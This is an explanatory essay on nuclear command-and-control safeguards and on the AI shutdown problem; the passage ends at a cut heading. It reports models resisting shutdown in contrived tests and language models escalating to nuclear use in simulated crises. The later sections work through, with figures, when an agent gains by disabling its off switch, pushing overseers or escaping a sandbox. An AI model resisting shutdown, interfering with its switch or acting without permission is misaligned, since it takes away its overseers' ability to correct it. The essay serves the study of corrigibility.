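There has been no accidental nuclear war in about 80 years. By the rule of three, that record is still consistent with a risk as high as 3 / 80, or nearly 4% a year. The table compares three possible levels of risk, assuming each stays the same every year.

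| Yearly risk of accidental nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 45% | 22% |
| 3.75% | 5% | 62% |

The record makes the highest of these risks look unlikely, but it barely helps to choose between the other two. Eighty years without an accidental nuclear war are only about twice as likely at an annual risk of 0.1% as at 1%. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because in the 1940s and early 1950s neither side had long-range missiles that could arrive within half an hour. Selection also biases the record, because an accidental war that killed most people would leave few to study it, so those who do study it will usually find no such war.

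False alarms provide more information than the absence of war because there have been many of them. The United States held four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or about 2.7 a year. If serious alarms continued at that rate, keeping the risk from them below 0.1% a year would require fewer than one in 2,700 to end in a launch. Officers handled all four correctly, but by the same statistical standard, four successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in two.

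## Can a nuclear launch be blocked, recalled or left to a machine?

If officers confirmed a false warning, or someone tried to fire a missile without permission, preventing a disaster would depend on the controls over the weapons. American designers follow an "always/never" rule, under which a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) treats the rule as a foundation of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. The two requirements conflict because any lock or stop command that could prevent a wrongful launch could also prevent one the president had ordered.

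A missile force can tolerate some failures to launch when ordered, but a single unauthorised launch could start a war. Suppose a country has 400 missiles with five safeguards each, and every safeguard has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking an ordered launch. About 20 missiles would stay in their silos, and the other 380 would deter an enemy almost as well as the full 400. These figures seem to strongly favour adding safeguards, but commanders worry more about a common-cause failure, which would stop every missile at once. If every missile needs a code and the code can't get through, none of them will launch.

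### Codes and keys

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons across Europe, some of them loaded on allied aircraft. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year were alarmed to find that a single American soldier might be guarding such an aircraft. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy responded with an order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), that committed the government to buying coded locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

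Permissive action links are locks built into nuclear weapons. Someone who captures the weapon can't use it without a code that higher commanders keep elsewhere. Later versions also disable themselves after several wrong guesses. If a code has six digits and the lock allows ten attempts, a thief who guesses at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it.

The armed forces resisted locks where they most feared losing contact. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) pointed out that thousands of weapons on US Navy vessels still had no locks and depended entirely on procedures. Submarines are hard to reach by radio and are the part of the force most likely to survive an attack, so a missing code could disable the weapons the president would be relying on.

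The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In the control centres for America's silo-based Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another centre must also send the launch command. A crew that believes a launch is unauthorised can send a command to block it, but only before the missiles leave.

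None of these controls restrains the president. A valid code shows that an order came from him, but an order based on a false alarm would carry the same code. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

The Minuteman codes have also long been disputed. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that SAC had set the codes to eight zeros and kept them that way until 1977. He said that crews, following their checklist, made sure nobody had dialled any other digit. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair had handled the equipment, but he was writing three decades later, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying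 the story. If Blair was right, the two-person rule would still have stopped one rogue officer from launching a missile, but enough officers working together would not have needed a secret code from outside. The motive he gave for SAC is at least plausible, since its commanders had long worried that a lock might delay an ordered launch.

### Protection against accidents

Codes and keys don't prevent a crash or fire from detonating a bomb. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through several of its arming steps as it fell. An engineer at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

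In 1968 the Defense Department required that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident be less than one in a million. Sandia's engineers came to rely on three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Isolation means enclosing the parts that set off the explosion in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The real firing signal still has to get in, so the barrier contains a switch that opens only for a particular pattern of pulses. Engineers call this incompatibility, because lightning or crushed wiring is extremely unlikely to reproduce the pattern. Inoperability deals with fires hot enough to destroy the barrier. Designers make some parts needed for detonation fail permanently at a lower temperature than the barrier does, so the weapon can no longer explode once the barrier fails.

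There have been too few accidents to show that the risk of one causing a nuclear explosion is below one in a million. By the rule of three, that would take 3 million accidents without a nuclear explosion, and the Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. Confidence in this limit comes from parts simple enough for engineers to analyse and test. The protection also works without a computer, a radio link or a decision by anyone at the scene.

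### Why nobody can recall a missile

Bomber crews on Cold War alert could fly to a set point outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received a further order. Nobody can turn back a ballistic missile. Its engines burn for only a few minutes, and its warheads then coast through space for most of the roughly half-hour flight. Missiles on test flights carry a radio-controlled destruct system like those on space rockets, but armed missiles don't.

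The Strategic Air Command (SAC) deliberately left out a system for disabling its missiles in flight. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who says SAC feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. Yet in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that if either launched a nuclear weapon by accident, it would "immediately make every effort" to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, found that the US government had deployed no means of doing this to a missile in flight. He searched military archives and questioned former officials but found no official study of the idea.

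Frankel proposed fitting armed missiles with "destructive action links". The satellites that watched for Soviet launches could also detect American ones. A control centre would check whether anyone had ordered the launch, and if not, the people with authority to launch would decide whether to destroy the missile. They would send the command through satellites, and he calculated that each transmitter would need no more than 12 watts.

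Disarming the warhead would have been the cheapest method, but the target country would still have seen it coming and might have retaliated. Frankel thought that even a non-nuclear explosion could be faked, so he suggested destroying the warhead in space with a very small nuclear explosion. The target country's satellites could detect the X-rays and confirm that the weapon was gone. Cruise missiles are easier to stop, since they take hours to arrive and could be redirected to an empty stretch of ocean.

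SAC objected that an enemy could use the same command to destroy missiles the president had meant to launch. Frankel's destruct code was a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. If the receiver accepted 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of guessing the code would be about 1 in 43 million. Officials could keep the codes in several places, or split each one so that no single centre held all of it. Once the president had made an irreversible decision to attack, commanders could also send a "disable" code that permanently turned off the destruct system.

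Frankel's figures adequately address the risk of someone guessing the code, but theft and design faults are more serious risks. If every missile carried the same receiver, one undiscovered flaw could expose all of them. The disable code protects against this only if it reaches the missiles before an enemy exploits the flaw, and communications may be failing by then. Frankel also reported that McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told him a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all. Retired submarine commanders disliked the receivers because they made the weapons more complicated, though they slightly preferred them to coded locks that could stop them from firing.

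A destruct system could also make leaders more willing to launch. Frankel thought it would give them about 20 more minutes to decide whether a warning was real, because they could fire some missiles and destroy them later if the warning proved false. But if a president launched 400 missiles on a false alarm and the destruct system worked 99% of the time, about four would still reach their targets. Frankel's case is much stronger for a single accidental launch, where the same system would fail one time in a hundred.

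The United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to stop aiming their missiles at each other. An American missile launched by accident should now fall in the ocean. Either side can restore the old targets within minutes, however, and neither can check whether the other has done so.

Accidental launches happen. In March 2022 India fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. India admitted the accident only two days later, after Pakistan had announced it.

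### A system that acts on silence

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly fail-deadly system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Losing contact with the leadership could lead to a nuclear launch rather than prevent one.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the system worked. Once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

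David Hoffman gives the fullest popular account in *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Instead, officers in the bunker would launch command rockets that flew across the country and broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles. People had to act at two points, first to activate the system in a crisis and then to launch the command rockets. It is less clear how free the officers were to refuse. They would have had little information beyond what the system showed them, and their orders presumably told them to launch if the system's conditions were met.

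Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, knowing that his country could retaliate even if he died. Without Perimeter, he might have felt that he had to launch before the missiles landed. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the sensors and the communication check being less likely to be wrong than the warning satellites. The two checks were not independent, because a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, whatever its cause, could both trigger the sensors and cut off communication with the leadership.

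The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could do little to deter an American attack. Schwartz and Horowitz say the system may still be active in some form.

Each British prime minister writes letters of instruction to the commanders of the country's nuclear missile submarines, who open them only if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the government. A decision still passes down to the commander when the government falls silent, but the commander has time to judge what the silence means.

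### Does the United States need a Dead Hand?

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, argued that the United States might need such a system. They worried that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly very fast and can change course, would leave a president too little time to respond. They also feared that an attack might kill the leadership or cut its communications before anyone could order retaliation. Their proposed system would use AI to detect an attack, select from responses that people had approved in advance and direct the nuclear forces. They reasoned that an enemy would be less likely to attack if it knew that retaliation was certain.

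Lowther and McGiffin identified a real problem, but automatic launch is a dangerous way to solve it. A system fast enough to act before the warheads landed would have to rely on warning sensors, which have repeatedly given false alarms. A system that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, would face fewer false alarms but would no longer save the missiles in their silos. The United States also has submarines that can retaliate days later. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly supported military AI, told reporters that he made an exception for nuclear command and control.

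Few specialists support automatic launch today, even among those who want more AI in the armed forces. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, concludes that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) recommends making forces better able to survive a first strike, which would reduce the fear that leads governments to consider automation.

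### Are automated threats more believable?

Automation might also appeal to a government that wants to threaten others. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window will probably win, because the other driver can see that he can't swerve. A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed country with nuclear weapons may seem to be bluffing, since carrying out the threat could destroy his own country. Letting a computer control the launch could make the threat more believable, because he could no longer change his mind. Any override would weaken the threat, which gives him a reason to leave one out.

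Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia and President Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed his order.

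| Participants | Did automation make a nuclear strike seem more likely? | Did it make people more willing to back down? | Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No clear effect | Yes |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No, about 39% in both versions | Yes, by about 9 points | No clear effect |

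In the first experiment, the researchers stated outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. They removed this statement from the two later experiments because a real system might include an override.

The results for members of Parliament (MPs) matter most because MPs are closer to the people who would decide, but these results are also the hardest to interpret. Nine percentage points in a group of 117 is only about ten people. These MPs became more willing to back down without thinking a nuclear strike any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about how a computer would behave, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters, but the experiment tested neither explanation.

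*Out of the Loop*, an earlier draft by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), also included a vague threat that didn't mention using nuclear weapons. On average, MPs put the chance of a nuclear strike at 34.3% after the vague threat, 38.5% after an explicit threat that left the launch under Putin's control, and 39.1% after an explicit threat to automate it. Making the threat explicit accounted for 4.2 percentage points of the 4.8-point increase.

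A real government would also have to convince its opponents that the automatic system existed. It would probably not show them the program, since they might find a weakness in it, and it could gain the same advantage by lying. The experiments avoided this problem by telling participants that the system was switched on. The results give some evidence that leaders could be tempted to automate, or pretend to, but they probably overstate how well the tactic would work.

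### What commanders want AI to do

The American military says it wants AI to help people make nuclear decisions. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays quotes his assurance that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Cotton also repeated a 2022 American commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

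Other governments have made narrower promises. Britain has promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, although in 2022 it also joined France and the United States in a broader statement like the American one. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In War on the Rocks, Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, who had argued for such a commitment, called it a valuable first step. Russia has made no similar pledge.

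The Biden–Xi statement covers only the final decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, imagines a chain of AI systems that collects and interprets satellite and radar data, then sends the president a confident recommendation, all without human involvement. The president would still make the decision, but would have no other information to base it on. Lin says existing promises leave unclear how far "the loop" extends into warning and advice.

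He doesn't oppose all AI in nuclear forces. He considers an application less risky if mistakes do little harm, companies already use something similar, people have time to review the results, there is a clear right answer, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and someone can limit the damage if it fails. The table applies three of these tests to some possible uses.

| Use of AI | Time for people to review it | Is there a clear right answer? | Can the work continue without it? |
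|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which missile parts will wear out | Days or weeks | Yes, engineers can inspect the parts | Yes, with scheduled replacements |
| Planning cruise missile routes in peacetime | Weeks | Partly, planners can simulate the flights | Yes, if human planners stay in practice |
| Combining data from warning sensors | Minutes | Known for past false alarms, but there has never been a real attack | Only if officers still see the original data |
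| Recommending a response to an attack | Minutes | No | Only if other advisers can reach the president |

### The disagreement over warning and advice

Supporters of AI in warning systems point out that a president may have only minutes to make a decision that civilisation could depend on. In a Lawfare podcast, one speaker summarises their case that AI can find a real signal among irrelevant data faster than people can, and then list possible responses. A faster and more accurate system would give a president more time to think. It might also detect a contradiction between two sensors that a tired officer had missed.

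Critics reply that people prevented disaster during past false alarms by doubting automated systems. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the simulated attack of November 1979 as real. This may be too pessimistic, because the satellites and radars detected no launches that morning. An AI that received its data through NORAD's faulty computers would probably have been fooled, but one connected directly to the sensors might have caught the mistake, as the officers did.

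Current AI systems learn statistical patterns from examples, and nobody has examples of a real nuclear attack. Developers can train a system on simulations, but it may then learn to recognise simulated attacks, like the one NORAD's computers displayed in 1979, rather than real ones. Lin adds that people generally can't follow how such a system reaches its conclusions, so a commander may not be able to find out why it reports high confidence.

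The benefit also depends on whether officers continue to judge for themselves. Suppose an AI and a team of officers each wrongly confirm one false alarm in 100. If they judge independently and both must agree, they will wrongly confirm only one in 10,000, or about one a century at the rate of alarms around 1980. If the officers just accept the AI's answer, they will wrongly confirm about one a year. As with shutdown channels that must agree, requiring both to confirm an attack also makes them more likely to miss a real one.

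Advice on how to respond is harder to evaluate than a warning. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The result suggests that a government should test an AI adviser for a tendency to escalate before letting it advise a president, though the models were playing a game and a military system might not recommend the same thing. Despite this result, AI Frontiers warns that the fear of AI launching weapons by itself distracts from more realistic dangers.

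Peters wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that refusing to use AI for analysis would itself be risky, because strategists have few past crises to learn from and simulations could expose their hidden assumptions. This is sensible in peacetime, when experts have months to examine the results. But if models escalate in nearly every game, thousands of games may reveal more about the models than about how national leaders would behave.

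AI could also increase the risk of nuclear war from outside NC3. Lin gives the example of an AI system authorized to attack satellites during a conventional war. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, the other side might think a nuclear attack was beginning. An AI that helped an enemy find submarines could weaken the main reason a president can safely wait before ordering a launch. A promise to keep nuclear launches under human control would not address either danger.

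### Laws, treaties and fail-safe reviews

American law barely addresses how much AI the military may use in nuclear warning. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The section is a statement of policy and sets no test that a warning system must pass. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it.

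Schwartz and Horowitz propose a treaty that would ban automated nuclear launch and require each member to put the ban into its own law. They admit that compliance might be impossible to check. Lin is more doubtful about agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces, because satellites that can photograph a missile silo can't show what a computer program does, and even inspectors could be deceived. A ban on automated launch might still discourage the kind of threat tested in the British experiments, since a government can't frighten its opponents with an automatic system unless it tells them about it. The ban would do less to prevent a secret system like Perimeter, or excessive reliance on AI in warning systems.

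Governments can reduce some of these risks without trusting their rivals. In a fail-safe review, a country examines its own nuclear weapons, warning systems and communications for ways that an accident, a mistake or sabotage could lead to a launch. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The Navy later began requiring submarine crews to receive a code from outside the submarine before they could launch, which dealt with the gap that Frankel had criticised. Congress ordered a new review in its fiscal 2022 defence legislation, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, has urged every nuclear-armed country to conduct one.

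Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether these reviews are thorough. Reviewers with access to the records could at least replay past false alarms through any proposed AI warning system and check whether officers catch its mistakes.

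## Would an AI system let itself be switched off?

The design of Chernobyl's control rods made the reactor speed up when an operator pressed the shutdown button. Knight Capital's program kept trading because it could no longer detect when to stop. Neither machine acted on information about its own off switch. An AI agent might, because it can read about the switch in the documents and messages it uses for its work, and can choose its actions partly by predicting whether somebody will use the switch.

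The philosopher Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, in *The shutdown problem*. MuZero almost certainly has no information about people's power to switch it off and no way to interfere, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. If an agent has that information and can interfere, whether it stops also depends on what the agent wants. Thornley uses "want" as shorthand, in the sense that a chess program acts as if it wants checkmate, whether or not it has any feelings about it.

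### The argument from goals

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that a machine could come to resist being turned off even if nobody had given it an instinct to survive, because most goals are easier to achieve if the machine stays on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this with the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

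Suppose a robot sent to fetch coffee has a 99% chance of succeeding if it disables its off switch, but only a 90% chance if it leaves the switch alone, because somebody may switch it off on the way. If fetching coffee is its only goal, it will disable the switch. Russell applies the same reasoning to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful.

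In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent won't necessarily be likely to take a step just because it would help achieve a goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The coffee robot could also have more than one goal. Disabling the switch raises its chance of getting the coffee by nine percentage points, so it would leave the switch alone if it counted tampering as a loss greater than 9% of the value of getting the coffee.

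Thorstad also thinks language models understand ordinary morality too well to pursue one goal at any cost. He asked one whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent halfway through a long task.

Thorstad (2026) adds in a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, that people who fear human extinction need a stronger claim, that machines would resist shutdown even when staying on would cause a catastrophe. But a catastrophe would also ruin most goals a machine might have. This is a good reply to the most extreme version of the argument, but people also need off switches for much smaller disasters, which might not interfere with the machine's goals at all.

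The argument from goals therefore shows that many machines would have a reason to resist shutdown, but not that this reason would outweigh their other reasons. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) and other studies have found that some recent models resist shutdown in contrived tests. These tests show that resistance can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

### The off-switch game

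In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design that would give a machine a reason not to interfere with its off switch. Their machine tries to do what is good for a person but is uncertain what that is. When considering an action, it can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, she allows the action when it is good for her and otherwise switches the machine off.

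Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its operator and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the operator's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because she will block the action whenever it is bad. The machine therefore waits, even though she may switch it off.

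Now suppose it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10. Acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so it still waits, but the advantage has shrunk from 6 to 0.2. In general, if the person never makes a mistake:

**advantage of waiting = the smaller of (chance the action is good × average gain) and (chance it is bad × average loss)**

Waiting is never worse than the other two options. If the machine is completely certain, waiting has no advantage, and any chance of human error is enough to make it stop waiting. The table assumes that the person is as likely to block a good action as to permit a bad one.

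| Machine's belief that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Wait, if the person makes no mistakes | Error rate at which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | About 43%, when it switches itself off |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | About 2%, when it acts without permission |

In this model, a cautious overseer gives a confident machine more reason to bypass her than a careless one does. An overseer who permits everything never uses the switch, so the machine has no reason to disable it. If she instead catches every bad action but wrongly blocks 3% of good ones, waiting for her is worth only 9.6, which is less than acting without her, so the machine acts.

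Sometimes a machine should ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the car has to estimate how likely its passenger is to make a mistake. A machine that wrongly judged an engineer to be as error-prone as a toddler would ignore the engineer too.

Designers could make machines less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes them less useful, especially if they have many actions to choose from. They also assumed that the machine could learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. If it has other sources of information, it may do better to disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

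Later work relaxed other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed for any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases in which each side has information that the other lacks. For example, a machine may have checked that a chemical is safe but be unable to show anyone the evidence. A sensible person might then block the chemical's use, and the machine couldn't distinguish that decision from a human error. In this version of the game, sharing more information can make the machine less willing to wait.

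### When the machine is wrong about its goals

In the off-switch game, the machine is uncertain about what people want, and its programmers have set up that uncertainty correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if they made a mistake. In his example, a risky action is worth either +2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and only she knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers got a plus or minus sign wrong, which would make the machine treat the −50 as a large gain.

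A machine with this fault takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because it rates every possibility as good. In 5% of cases the machine has the fault and the action is harmful. This causes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 anyone could gain, so the person would be better off without the machine. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey, because the faulty machine still rates going ahead above shutting down.

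Carey then supposed that the programmers had hard-wired the machine to obey the shutdown command. The person can now ask for a safe action worth 1 and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one instead. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But if a faulty machine can find a route that avoids the point where the command works, it will take that route, and the average becomes negative again.

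Carey concluded that results like those of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He thought developers should look for a shutdown mechanism that works as long as one small, verified part of the program is correct. The off-switch game still shows why an overconfident machine is hard to correct. However, its reassuring result applies to machines that are already nearly right, while people most need the switch when a machine is far from right.

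### Paying a machine to accept shutdown

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out what they wanted from a machine that accepts correction, which they called "corrigible". Carey lists four of their requirements:

- The machine has an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself.
- It has an incentive to create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

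Rewarding the machine for shutting down is an obvious way to meet the first two requirements, but the wrong reward creates a new problem. Suppose the machine expects to earn 10 points by finishing its work. A shutdown reward of 8 points gives it a reason to stop people from pressing the button, while a reward of 12 gives it a reason to press the button immediately, or to behave badly enough that somebody else does. In Carey's version with a large reward, the machine shuts down even when it is working properly, so it never does anything useful.

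A reward of exactly 10 points should make the machine indifferent, but then any other small gain or loss will decide what it does. If it loses 0.01 points by avoiding the button, it will accept shutdown. If it can gain 0.01 points by using the button's computing power elsewhere, it will get rid of the button. The designers could tell it to break ties by asking a person, but the reward makes almost every choice a tie, so it would ask constantly.

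### Learning from interruptions

Interruptions during training could also teach a machine to avoid its off switch. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that whether this happens depends on how the machine learns. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for each load it brings in from the yard, but staff interrupt half of its trips because of rain. A method that learns from what happened will value a trip at about 5 points, so the robot may start to avoid the yard. A method that learns from the best action available at each step will still value a trip at 10.

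Methods of the latter kind, which engineers call off-policy, can learn the same behaviour as they would without interruptions, provided these aren't too frequent. This is useful during training, but the result doesn't cover a machine that already has information about its switch and a plan that shutdown would spoil. It also doesn't automatically apply to language models, which developers usually train by other methods.

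### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proved three theorems about agents that can affect whether somebody presses their shutdown button. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of pressing the button if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent interferes and 90% if the agent encourages them to press it. If the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7, interfering 9.4 and encouraging 4.6, so the agent will interfere. If it valued shutting down more than staying on, it would encourage the person to press the button.

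This agent would leave the button alone only if it had no preference about whether the button was pressed. Thornley's second theorem suggests that this will be rare, because an agent that can tell good results from slightly better ones will usually prefer one of the two outcomes. His third theorem is that a more patient agent will give up more now to control the button later. If interfering loses the agent 1 point today but gains it an average of 40 points next year, it will interfere unless it values next year's points at less than a fortieth of today's. An agent that impatient would be bad at long projects.

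The theorems hold only under certain conditions, so Thornley suggests looking for a condition that a safe and useful agent could break. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad thinks an agent that respects people's wishes would break this condition once somebody asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which likes to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. An agent asked to shut down also learns that somebody expects it to do harm, so it may conclude that shutting down is better.

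Carey's faulty machine shows why this reply is weak, since a request helps only if the agent interprets it correctly and cares about the answer. Thorstad says that anyone who expects a machine to be so badly wrong needs to argue for that expectation. That is fair in a debate about whether AI will destroy humanity, but an engineer designing an off switch has to assume that something has already gone wrong.

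Thorstad is more convincing about another formal result. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that training is equally likely to produce any set of goals that fits the training examples, and showed that most of those goals would favour avoiding shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad replies that a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. If so, the goals aren't equally likely, although some may still generalise badly to new situations.

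### A machine that doesn't care how long it runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes that last the same length of time. Suppose an agent can finish 8 tasks if somebody switches it off after an hour or 20 if it runs all day, with equal chances of each. Disabling the switch takes as long as one task but raises the chance of running all day to 90%.

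| | Tasks finished in an hour | Tasks finished in a day | Average, counting the chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Disable the switch | 7 | 19 | 17.8 |

An ordinary agent decides by the last column and disables the switch. Thornley's agent compares outcomes of the same length, an hour with an hour and a day with a day. Disabling the switch is worse in both cases, so it leaves the switch alone. It still has a reason to work well, because it prefers to finish more tasks in the same time.

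Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple simulated agents along these lines to collect coins on a grid. The agents did almost as well as possible for each length of game and showed almost no tendency to make games longer or shorter. Thorstad objects that running for longer is often the right choice. In one of his examples, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but one that is neutral about game length chooses the short game about half the time, and would do so even if the long game offered a thousand extra coins.

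Thorstad calls this loss of performance a high "safety tax". Whether the training is worth this loss depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it and how much harm they could do. The coin games show that the training can work in a very simple setting, but not that it would work in an agent with access to a company's email and bank accounts.

### A machine that wants to be switched off

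Another approach is to rank shutdown above everything else, so that no amount of useful work can outweigh it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe agents need such rankings, which mathematicians call non-Archimedean.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown the system's main goal, with useful work as its second choice. The idea of a machine that seeks shutdown is about ten years old. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early version as fairly safe but not very useful, because it would shut itself down instead of working. Conitzer would avoid this by putting the shutdown button where only a dangerously capable system could reach it, so that a weaker one gives up on shutdown and does its work.

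He imagines two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, one inside the other. The outer one is as strong as possible, the inner one is deliberately weak, and the shutdown button sits between them. For example, if unrestricted internet access would make the system dangerous, its developers could create a web page that shuts it down when anyone visits, and tell the system the address. As soon as it could reach the internet freely, it would visit the page and shut down.

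Conitzer shows that this would prevent a dangerous system from being built, but only if four things are true:

- Any system capable enough to be dangerous would already be able to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system that can escape but isn't yet dangerous before they try a stronger one.
- That system escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

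Suppose capability were a single score, with escape possible at 60 and danger beginning at 80. Developers who raised it 10 points at a time would get a warning before it reached 80, but a jump from 55 to 85 would skip the warning. Real systems have many separate abilities, and developers would need to provide a way out for each dangerous one, including abilities they hadn't thought of.

Conitzer admits these assumptions are strong. A system might copy itself before shutting down, to make sure the job was done, or wait until it had finished its other work. People might come to depend on a system for years before it found the button. He also worries that a company whose product kept switching itself off would strengthen the inner sandbox. His proposal could be useful as an extra warning, but its last assumption, like any other warning, requires restraint from developers.

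### Putting the stop outside the model

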